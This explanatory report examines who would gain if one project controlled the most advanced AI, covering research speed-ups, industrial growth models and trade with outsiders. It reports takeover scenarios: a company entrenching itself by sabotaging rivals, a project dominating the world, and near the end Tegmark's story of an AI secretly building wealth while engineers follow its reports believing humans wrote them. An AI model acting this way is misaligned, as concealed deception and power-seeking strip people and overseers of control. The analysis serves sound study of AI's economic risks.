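# Who would gain if one project controlled the most advanced AI and the industry built with it

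## The scenario and the economic terms it needs

Very advanced AI could produce a great deal of wealth, and people who study its economics disagree about who would get it. In one scenario, a single company, government programme or small group alone controls the most advanced AI systems and uses them to build an industry decades ahead of anyone else's. In this report, "the project" means that body, and "outsiders" means the people, firms and governments with no ownership or control of it. The project might keep nearly all of the wealth. Alternatively, its customers and suppliers might get most of the benefit, because they own the factories and mines the project needs and because technology tends to spread through sale, copying, leaks and independent discovery, which economists call diffusion.

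No project has ever held such a lead, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from economic theory, calculations about growth, and the history of countries that got ahead in industry.

### The scenario

The scenario usually involves an intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion. An intelligence explosion is rapid progress in AI that happens because AI does the AI research. In an industrial explosion, physical production accelerates rapidly once machines can build and run more machines without human labour. Only one project has the intelligence explosion, at least for a while, and it tries to use it to start an industrial explosion.

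Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches how one company might come to control the most advanced AI. The company automates AI research before its rivals do and makes rapid progress for a time. It then entrenches itself by buying most of the world's AI computing power, lobbying for friendly regulation, or even sabotaging competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, but very little of the world's physical capital, which the essay puts at roughly $400 trillion. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, judges it plausible but unlikely that such a company would go on to out-produce everyone else. The scenario is useful here because it separates control of cognitive labour from ownership of physical capital.

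The scenario makes three strong assumptions: the project is far ahead; the economy outside it still runs much as it does today, with human workers and ordinary factories and banks; and everyone, including the project, respects property and contracts. The last assumption is the shakiest. As Forethought points out, a government would have strong security reasons to step in. A project far enough ahead might also hold what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world, and would then honour contracts only if it chose to. The assumption is still useful because it lets us work out what trade alone would do before we consider force.

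### A factory, a price and a monopoly

A hypothetical factory in Germany earns its owners €10 million a year. If the project's AI directed the workers and machines, the factory would earn €100 million before paying for the AI. Supplying the AI would cost the project €10 million, mostly in computing time it could have put to other uses.

The AI is worth €90 million a year to the owners because they earn that much more with it. Subtracting the project's €10 million cost leaves a surplus of €80 million. The surplus is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, which is the total gain from the exchange.

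How the two sides split the gain from a deal depends on their fallbacks, meaning what each would get without one. A party's fallback sets the least it will accept. The owners can always go back to earning €10 million, so they will pay at most €90 million. The project can always use its computers for something else, so it will take no less than €10 million. Any price in between leaves both better off. With the same technology, a price of €85 million gives the project a gain of €75 million and the owners a gain of €5 million, while a price of €15 million reverses those gains.

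Monopoly, meaning a single seller, pushes the price towards the top of that range. In a nearly identical example from Forethought, a single American AI company might charge German manufacturers monopoly prices and take most of the gains from trade. If several AI companies competed, they might bid the price down until the manufacturers kept most of the gains.

Even a rival with a weaker AI can limit what the project charges. Suppose a second laboratory sells such an AI for €10 million, and the factory would earn €60 million with it, or €50 million after paying. The owners' fallback rises from €10 million to €50 million, and the most they will now pay the project is also €50 million. The size of the project's technical lead therefore matters economically, because what a monopolist can charge depends on how much better its product is than the next best alternative.

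The project ultimately wants things it cannot yet make, which prices in money can obscure. If the factory pays in machine parts, in lots worth €1 million each, the project receives 85 lots for each year of AI it supplies at the high price and 15 at the low price. The project's terms of trade are the amount of imports it receives per unit it exports. They can worsen even for a monopolist. If the project orders so many parts that their price doubles, its €85 million buys only about 42 lots.

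### What "capturing the gains" can mean

A claim that the project would capture the gains might refer to output, meaning the share of the world's goods that its own machines make. It might instead refer to the surplus from trade, as in the factory example, or to lasting assets, meaning the share of land, mines, factories and company stock that the project owns once things settle down. People switch between these meanings, but the project's share can be very different under each.

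In the factory example at €85 million, the goods are made in Germany, so the physical output is Germany's, but the project takes 94% of the surplus. Ownership has not changed, and it never will if the project spends its gains on salaries and entertainment. If the project instead spends €75 million a year on shares, and the owners will sell at a fixed valuation of €500 million, it will own the whole factory in under seven years, with all the machines still in Germany.

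Forethought expects something like this split, at least in location. It predicts in its essay that even if the United States had a large lead in AI, most manufacturing would take place in other countries, because they have most of the world's workers and factories, and each generation of robots would build the next one nearby. It leaves open whether American companies could still take most of the surplus and, over time, buy up the physical capital.

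Conversely, a project that stops trading has no surplus from trade to divide, yet it could come to make nearly all of the world's goods. A lead in output can also fade while ownership lasts. Forethought imagines a country with 90% of world output that eventually reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, after which the others catch up. If that country has claimed the resources of the solar system in the meantime, its lead becomes permanent. Those resources are large, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This thought experiment assumes that everyone else does nothing to stop the country from claiming them.

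The division of the surplus probably matters most for outsiders' living standards in the first years. Over a longer period, ownership of the assets probably matters most, because the owners keep receiving the income after the technological lead has gone.

### How months become decades

A lead can be measured in calendar time or in the years outsiders would need to catch up at their own pace. The two measures differ when the project's research speeds up and nobody else's does. If the project's research runs 100 times faster for six months, it makes progress that would have taken 50 years at the old pace. Outsiders make half a year of progress, so the gap is 49.5 years. In general, if both start level, the gap is *t* × (*s* − 1), where *t* is the calendar time since the project sped up and *s* is the speed-up.

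| Research speed-up | Gap after six months | Time needed to open a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 months | 30 years |
| 3× | 1 year | 15 years |
| 10× | 4.5 years | 3 years 4 months |
| 100× | 49.5 years | under 4 months |

The formula assumes that outsiders keep their old pace, so the "50-year lead" applies only to those who don't speed up. A rival that gets the same hundredfold speed-up six months after the project did reaches every milestone six months after the project does.

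The hundredfold figure is an assumption, and the published estimates mostly fall well short of it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that AI improving its own software would pack more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. It does not expect thirty years of progress in one "absent a major paradigm shift". The paper's model replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much cognitive labour. Yet software progress at first speeds up only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and the model holds that fixed. Software improvement also has a limit. Effective computing power in AI development has lately grown about tenfold a year, so thirty years of progress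 would take thirty tenfold gains, and the paper guesses that only 6 to 16 remain before software reaches its limit. The authors do not put much faith in the specific numbers, and holding computing power fixed biases them downwards.

Those estimates are for AI itself. For technology in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a century of progress could happen in a decade, and say this may be an understatement. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. They also expect progress to speed up much more in mathematics, computer science and anything that can be simulated than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. A project described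 as "50 years ahead" would therefore not be that far ahead in every field.

There is now one measurement of a real speed-up, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, for 11 weeks and found that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

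Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace of research takes something like a tenfold speed-up of researchers' work, because people are only one input and computing power is the other. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and the speed-up of labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software progress. A hundredfold acceleration of software would therefore take a ten-thousandfold acceleration of labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. So AI that thinks 100 times faster than people would not make research advance 100 times faster. Cotra also thinks today's twofold acceleration could compound very quickly.

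Even if the hundredfold figure is too high, a tenfold one could still give a lead of decades, but only if the project stayed alone at the front for more than three years.

### How close the race is in late 2026

On public evidence, nobody is in the project's position today, and several laboratories are close together at the front. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic and OpenAI level at 169 and Google at 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Such leads tend to be short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on this index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Which model leads also depends on the test. OpenAI's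 GPT-6.2 Astra is bad at software engineering but comes first on the benchmark that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind. In the newest estimate, from 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the public frontier and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year. All of these comparisons use released models, and a laboratory may have something stronger in private.

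A three-month lead is small at the old pace of research. But if research sped up a hundredfold in the leading laboratory first, three months would put it nearly 25 years ahead, measured at the old pace. The small gap between laboratories today is therefore weak evidence about how far apart they would be after such a speed-up.

### Before and after self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency is the point at which the project can keep growing without buying labour, machines or parts from outsiders. It divides the scenario into two periods because reaching it changes the project's fallback.

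In the first period the project has designs and cognitive labour but still needs other people's factories. Even whole countries are in this position. The computer chip supply chain runs through many of them, and Forethought notes that a United States cut off from trade would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has already learned. Forethought supposes, purely for illustration, that a sudden break might cut every side's output to a third of its previous level. A single company would presumably do worse. If the German factory from the earlier example makes parts that the project can get nowhere else, and the project would lose €200 million of production without them, the owners' refusal to sell becomes a serious threat, and they can ask for much more than the cost of the parts.

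In the second period the project makes those parts itself, so the owners have no leverage from threatening to withhold them, but they need the AI as much as before. The project may still trade, but only where trading leaves it better off than acting alone.

Forethought thinks gradual decoupling is especially plausible, with the leader replacing foreign suppliers one by one and accepting somewhat slower growth while it does so. Decoupling may also never happen. The essay describes the project as racing to build up physical capital before another company automates AI research and ends its monopoly, perhaps within months or a few years. If the project still depends on its suppliers at that point, it loses its pricing power over them, but if it is already self-sufficient, it can keep its industry without the monopoly. The outcome depends largely on how fast machines can build more machines.

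## How an automated industry would start and how fast it could grow

No economy has run without human labour, so nobody has measured how fast machines could build more machines. The published estimates are based on data from today's factories, records of how costs fall as production grows and, for the far future, biology. In two detailed estimates, a fully automated industry could double its output in about a year. Reaching full automation would take longer, and a project with few factories of its own would depend on other people's in the meantime.

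### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. At first, people do the physical work, following instructions from AI. Robots then replace the people, and eventually atomic-scale machines do the building. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods.

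Using AI to direct human workers requires better AI but no new machinery. Workers might wear cameras and microphones and get advice in real time, while other AI systems plan the factory and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold, based on three rough guesses that multiply to twelve. Bringing ordinary workers up to the standard of the best would double output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it. Moving office workers into manual jobs, once AI does their thinking more cheaply, would double it again.

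Ten looks high. Twice as many workers will produce twice as much only if they have enough machines and materials. The tripling from better organisation is also hard to square with *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In the US data Binder uses, a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and he counts only a third of the spread between plants as something AI could close. The two estimates may measure productivity differently, but Binder's figures imply a gain of 15 or 20%, far less than a tripling.

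People can only get so efficient, so in the second stage AI-controlled robots and other machines take over their work. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself, but a group of factories could, by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long that would take.

One way to estimate the growth rate is to compare the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022 US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints "bn" for both, evidently a slip). If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years. Factories that run day and night under better management could double it faster, and the note's estimate is a year or less.

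The other method estimates the doubling time from how long a robot would take to pay for itself. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and does the job of a worker who earns $40,000 a year. It works around the clock and as well as the best workers, so it does six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and pays for itself in five months. Five months is too short a doubling time, because today's price covers only a share of an existing factory, and robots that doubled that fast would need new factories within weeks. After correcting for this and for cheaper AI labour, the authors again get about a year, though they trust this method less. The main text gives the doubling time as "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years" for the real world. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

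Robots should then get cheaper to make, following a learning curve in which costs fall by the same percentage each time production doubles. If a robot costs half as much to build, the same factories can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Across the whole economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of output. Forethought guesses that halving the cost of robots would take one to five doublings.

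That range makes a large difference to how fast the industry could grow. Suppose the number of robots first doubles in a year, and the pace doubles after every three doublings. Nine doublings, which would give 512 times as many robots, would then take five and a quarter years: three years for the first three, eighteen months for the next three and nine months for the last three. They would take about two years if the pace doubled after every doubling, and seven years if it doubled after every five. The note has only one learning-curve figure for robots themselves, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide the raw data.

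Old learning curves also might not continue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* stresses evidence that discoveries are getting much harder to make. Past learning curves presumably include the effect of a growing research effort, so extending them through nine quick doublings assumes that research will keep up. AI might speed research up enough, at least where progress doesn't depend on slow experiments.

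The evidence for the nanotechnology stage is weaker still. Forethought bases its estimate of the maximum growth rate on animals, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, which suggests that something can copy itself quickly and still behave in fairly complex ways, but neither can do industrial work such as smelting steel. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reaches a similar estimate from engineering. A stripped-down solar power system, built to last one year instead of 25, could take ten days to a month to produce enough energy to copy itself and its factories. He leaves open whether robots, vehicles and computer chips would take longer.

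### How fast an economy can copy itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter article by the same author, gives the most careful estimate for ordinary technology. Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, but no other new technology.

The calculation starts from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The US government compiles them from business surveys. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017, though the calculation uses 398. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief invented the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

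Binder then replaces the workers with machines. Each industry has to buy robots and computing in proportion to its current labour spending. In the technical version, a $30,000 robot body does the physical work of about four full-time employees, and a data-centre server, which costs $425,000 including the building and cooling, does the mental work of about 130.

Finally he uses a result from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production. For each good, the economy's yearly output has to cover three uses:

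output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

With hundreds of goods, this becomes *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*, where *x* is the list of outputs. Per unit of output, *A* gives the materials each industry uses up, *D* the equipment it wears out, and *B* the equipment it needs. Solving the equation gives a single growth rate *g* and the one mix of industries that can sustain it.

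An economy with two industries is small enough to solve by hand. One industry makes machines, the other makes steel, and both use machines. Each machine in the first industry builds one new machine a year from 30 tonnes of steel, and each machine in the second makes 70 tonnes of steel a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and labour is free.

Suppose there are 100 machines and *n* of them build machines. Each year, they need 30*n* tonnes of steel, and the others make 70 × (100 − *n*) tonnes. Steel supply matches demand when *n* is 70, so 70 machines build 70 new ones and the remaining 30 make the 2,100 tonnes of steel this takes. Any other split would leave either steel or machines idle. Ten machines wear out, leaving a net gain of 60, or *g* = 0.6 a year. New machines go straight to work, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm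 of 2) divided by *g*, which is about 14 months.

If every machine needs a robot to operate it, and a robot takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as a machine, the same effort yields about 64 machines with their robots instead of 70 machines. The growth rate drops to 0.54 and the doubling time rises to between 15 and 16 months. Robots slow growth only a little because they take a small share of the steel and machine time.

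*The AI Industrial Explosion* reports the full calculation for factories running around the clock, as in a wartime emergency. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
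| Equipment takes 1 month to come into use, buildings 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder's main estimate, from this method, is that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. The same method applied to 18 rich countries gives an average doubling time of 1.3 years, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data looked unreliable.

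Two of the article's simpler statements are more optimistic than the tables behind them, though neither correction would stretch the timescale from years to decades. Binder writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Reinvesting half roughly halves the growth rate, so 20 months matches the table rows that leave out construction delays. With delays included, the doubling time would be about 28 months. He also writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in the series it lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

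The faster an economy grows, the more a delay slows it, because a machine could have spent each month of waiting building others. If new machines in the two-industry economy sat idle for half a year before starting work, the growth rate would fall from 0.6 to about 0.46 per year and the doubling time would rise from 14 months to 18.

Changing production methods could speed up growth. Today's factories use a lot of machinery because workers are expensive. With cheap robots, it would be profitable to return to older methods that need more labour and less equipment. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might suit this economy better than a modern one with five. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this and other changes in method could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, still without new inventions. The estimate depends on rough guesses about how flimsy and short-lived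 equipment could be.

Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining raw materials would do little to slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper is one of the harder cases. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's equipment would mean mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The ore would also get poorer, approaching a grade of about 0.1% once the economy was ten times its present size. Below that grade, copper is scattered through ordinary rock and takes perhaps a hundred times as much energy to extract, or more. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the equipment would be somewhat bulkier.

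Energy is a bigger constraint. By the series' estimate, expanding the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the world's oil. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Not counting construction delays, an economy running on solar panels and four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months, and one running on nuclear power in about 17. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, since Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage is far too little. In the article, he puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

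### Whether growth would really be this fast

Most economists expect much slower growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The survey included 69 economists and ended in February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. The median forecast in every group was that US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of goods and services produced, would grow by 2.5% a year. The researchers also asked about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can help in any factory in the world. Even in that scenario, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate at which the economy would double in about 20 years.

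Part of this gap comes from measuring different things. GDP counts goods at their prices. If machines made steel and houses almost for nothing, those goods would count for less in GDP, and services people still wanted from other people, such as babysitting, would count for more. The number of machines could therefore double every year while GDP grew much more slowly. Binder counts physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP. Karger and colleagues also told respondents what AI would be able to do, and that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay its use. The economists mentioned slow adoption in the past, political reactions and infrastructure shortages.

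In the series, Binder treats forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation won't happen. The survey only partly supports this. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because of when they expected it to arrive. Many economists who were told to assume such AI still did not expect fast growth. However, the scenario had AI surpassing people at most tasks, and an economy that automates most tasks can behave very differently from one that automates all of them.

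The best-developed argument for slow growth is that the tasks not yet automated will limit output. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a set of tasks that must all be done, so speeding up one task helps only until the others become the limit. The paper fits this model to US data going back to about 1950 and runs it forward. Growth accelerates very slowly, though it eventually passes 5% a year. Output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. For the next 75 years, the results are nearly the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep a few of them forever.

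Jones and Tonetti's numbers are provisional. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of the work machines had already taken over, and they call this the paper's main weakness. In one draft, they estimate that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and in another they estimate at least 3.

Binder replies that the tasks left to people would slow growth less than one might think, because workers freed from other tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This holds if the freed workers can do the remaining tasks and if those tasks take up only a twentieth of the labour.

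The two sides differ mostly in their starting point. Binder assumes that machines can already do nearly everything and asks what happens next, while Jones and Tonetti ask how machines get that far and estimate the pace from history. If one project's research has jumped decades ahead, history is probably a poor guide to how soon machines will be able to do a task, but it may still be a decent guide to how long firms take to reorganise around them.

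Governments could also ban the robots or slow their adoption. Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not to stop it. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and he thinks some country would allow it because that country would soon be far richer than its neighbours. His argument depends on many countries having access to the technology. If only one project has it, the government of the country where its computers are located might be able to stop the industrial explosion alone.

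Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects more generally that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because von Neumann's growth rate is a maximum, reached only if everyone invests for growth. To get from that maximum to a forecast, Binder relies on competition. If two equal countries can both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have twice the production of the second after two years. Neither country wants to fall behind, so both have a reason to reinvest heavily. A project with no rivals would be under less pressure to do so, though it might still hurry if it expected rivals soon.

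The ceiling is more useful as evidence against the opposite claim, that physical limits alone would keep the project small for decades. On these numbers, those limits would not keep it small once it had a working automated industry, though most of the difficulty is in building the first one.

### What is scarce at the start

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for growing quickly because it makes many consumer goods and services but little of the equipment that makes other equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares each industry's current share of US output with its share in an economy growing as fast as possible.

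| Industry | Share now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Basic metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Suppose that in the two-industry economy, 80 of the 100 machines make consumer goods that people won't give up, 14 build machines and 6 make steel. The 14 build 14 machines a year, but 10 of those replace worn-out ones, leaving 4 extra. If all the extra machines go into building machines and making steel, that part of the economy grows each year by 0.6 times its size, minus the 8 replacement machines it must send to the consumer industries. The total takes 4.6 years to reach 200 machines. The next doubling takes only 1.8 years, because by then most of the machines are building machines or making steel.

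The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same for 71 real industries, with an imaginary planner who invests as well as possible and never lets consumption fall. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity is the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. It cannot double in the first two years even if the planner reinvests everything. If the planner reinvests half of output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, electricity takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Tearing down buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because most are homes, shops and hospitals that people are using.

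Those figures are for the whole United States. A single project would start with far less, so a simpler model in the same part of the series fits its situation better. In that model, investors put a fixed fraction *f* of GdP each year into an automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If the sector grows at a yearly rate *g* and needs *k* units of capital for each unit of yearly output, its output matches that of the rest of the economy after ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)/*g* years. Binder gets about five years if *f* is 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and about twelve years if *f* is 0.1%. When *g* is 0.6, each tenfold cut in investment adds less than four years. So a project could start small and still grow very large, although its monopoly on AI might last less than four years.

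In the model, outsiders sell the sector what it needs at ordinary prices. Binder expects prices to be higher at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Machine tools, which cut and shape the metal parts of other machines, would be scarce from the start, and so would construction capacity. Most factories take one or two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Electricity would stay scarce for longer. Robots would be less of a problem, since he expects production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

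Computer chips are more contentious. One reader of the series argued that the most advanced chip factories would be the main bottleneck because they are complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that chipmakers could make up for long delivery times by expanding more at once. But he conceded that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in the tables.

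That concession matters more for the project's independence than for its growth rate. In an input-output table, a dollar's worth of chipmaking equipment counts much the same as a dollar's worth of lathes. But ASML is the only company that can make one of the tools needed for the most advanced chips, so the project could make 99% of its equipment by value and still depend on ASML.

Tasks that still needed people would have a similar effect. An economy in which people do one task in twenty can grow twentyfold by moving its workers into those tasks, but the project would have to keep hiring outsiders to do them, no matter how fast its machines multiplied.

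## What the project could buy from outsiders and sell to them

Until the project is self-sufficient, it can keep buying what it needs only while it has something to sell. Claims about this trade rest mostly on economic reasoning with illustrative numbers, but there is a little direct evidence from 2026, when AI companies withheld some of their best models.

### What it would need

At first, the project would need manual workers, such as electricians, welders, machinists and crane drivers, because capable robots are still rare. No single worker is essential, and good pay would attract plenty. But most live far from the project's data centres and wouldn't move, so the project would have to bring the work to them.

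The factories are mostly in those same places. An existing plant can often switch to a new product within months, much sooner than anyone could build a new plant. The project would especially want machine tools and electricity, which would both be scarce. Copper and iron ore come from many mines, so the project would not depend on any one miner. Rare earths, which robot motors use, are harder to secure because China refines most of the world's supply.

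Thousands of landowners could offer the project a site for a factory, but usually only one authority can approve a factory or mine on a given site. If that authority refused, the project would have to look for a place where approval was more likely.

Practical know-how may be the hardest thing to buy. The staff of a chip factory might know which vibration means a pump is about to fail, and nobody may have written it down. A very capable AI could rediscover much of such knowledge through experiments, but it would need machines and time. Hiring the staff, paying the firm for help or buying the firm might be quicker.

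### German workers with American instructions

In Forethought's German example, all the physical inputs are outside the leading country. American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use existing factories and machines to build new products, such as robots.

Suppose the factory has 500 workers and normally makes gearboxes. The AI runs in an American data centre. It looks over the factory's machines and designs a robot whose parts they can cut. It sends cutting programs to the machines and spoken instructions to the workers' headsets, then watches through cameras and corrects mistakes. The steel and electricity are German, and only information crosses the Atlantic. After a year, the factory has built 1,000 robots.

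Who owns the robots depends on the contract. If the German firm paid a fee for advice, they belong to the firm. If the project hired the firm as a manufacturer, they belong to the project. The two could also split them, and the split matters in the long run because robots can help to build more robots. Say the firm keeps 400 and the project 600, and each side's stock then doubles every year. After five years the firm has 12,800 robots and the project has 19,200, so the firm still has 40%. If the firm had instead sold its 400 robots and spent the money on a new headquarters, it would have the building but none of the 12,800 robots.

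Even if the project owned all the robots, Germany could tax them, ban their export or, in a crisis, seize them. The firm would also keep the drawings, the machine settings and a year of experience, so it could probably build the same model again without help, though it couldn't design the next one. If the robots need the project's AI to do anything useful, the project could disable even robots it doesn't own by switching the AI off.

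Forethought concludes that using AI abroad on this scale would make it very hard to stop the technology from spreading. In its example, several American companies compete for the business, and a government ban on foreign sales would cost them a great deal of revenue. A project with no rivals would be freer to work only with factories in its own country, but it would then lose access to most of the world's workers and machines.

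### What each sale would teach the buyer

Many of the things the project could sell would also help outsiders catch up. The table starts with the sales from which outsiders would probably learn the least.

| What the project sells | What the buyer could learn |
|---|---|
| Entertainment | Almost nothing about AI or industry |
| Drugs | Which molecule works, but not how to find the next one |
| Finished goods, such as batteries or robots | How the object fits together, though not always how to make it |
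| Software | Much of its design if the buyer has a copy, and less if the project runs it remotely |
| Cognitive work | A large supply of worked examples for training another AI |
| Designs and factory instructions | Most of what it takes to make the product again |

This ranking is a judgement, and parts of it could be wrong for particular products. Forethought supports two of the rows. It points out that customers who buy access to an AI over the internet can train their own models on its outputs, and that a seller can't realistically stop a foreign buyer from taking apart a chip or a robot. It's unclear how well such reverse engineering would work, since a buyer may understand an object without being able to manufacture it.

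Even advertising a product can help others copy it. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. In Forethought's view, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Patents have the same drawback, because an inventor normally has to publish how the invention works to get one.

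The products that are safest for the project to sell also do the least for the buyer's own production. A film entertains people, but a better lathe design lets a factory make more of everything it uses the lathe for. The design is therefore worth more to an industrial buyer and riskier for the project to sell.

### Selling the second best

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has suggested that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, would keep its best AI and physical technology for itself and sell the second best. Outsiders would buy it because anything they could make themselves would be much worse. OpenBrain would spend the money on raw materials and physical labour, and use those to build an industry of robots that can make more robots. Once that industry was large enough, OpenBrain would no longer need the money.

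The factory from the first section earns €10 million a year without AI and €100 million with the project's best, so its owners will pay up to €90 million for the best AI. If the project sells them only its second-best, which raises earnings to €80 million, they will pay up to €70 million, and the project gives up at most 22% of its revenue from the factory. But if a rival's AI would leave the owners with €50 million after paying for it, the most they will pay the project falls from €50 million to €30 million, a loss of 40%. A project with no close rival therefore loses a smaller share of its revenue by holding back its best AI, and can also afford to sell something well below its best.

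The plan is weakest where a supplier has no substitute. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay, thinks ASML could use its monopoly to demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replies that OpenBrain could buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers to supply OpenBrain instead and have its own machines in under six months. Davidson expects building the machines to take many months, because ASML built up its factories from years of its suppliers' output and keeps much of its knowledge offline or in employees' heads. Kokotajlo also mentions hacking and bribery, but these are ruled out here by the assumption that property and contracts are respected. Most other suppliers have competitors, so they would find it hard to hold out together.

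MIT professor Max Tegmark tells a more detailed story of the same kind in *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt in Nautilus from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a company, builds an AI called Prometheus and uses ordinary markets to pay for everything that follows.

The team begins with small online chores, such as transcribing recordings, on a marketplace run by Amazon. It earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on rented computers, and customers pay after about eight hours, so its money doubles three times a day. This growth stops at about $1 million a day, because the supply of chores is running out and higher earnings would attract attention. The team next considers selling computer games and other software, which might bring in billions. It decides against both because it can't be sure what complicated programs written by Prometheus would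 do on other people's computers.

It chooses animated films and series instead, which are digital, valuable and easy for people to check. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month of launch and more than $100 million a day after three months. The money pays for engineers and for data centres built from off-the-shelf parts. Prometheus then writes research reports, and the hired engineers follow them, believing that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Within two years the engineers are making the best computer hardware in the world.

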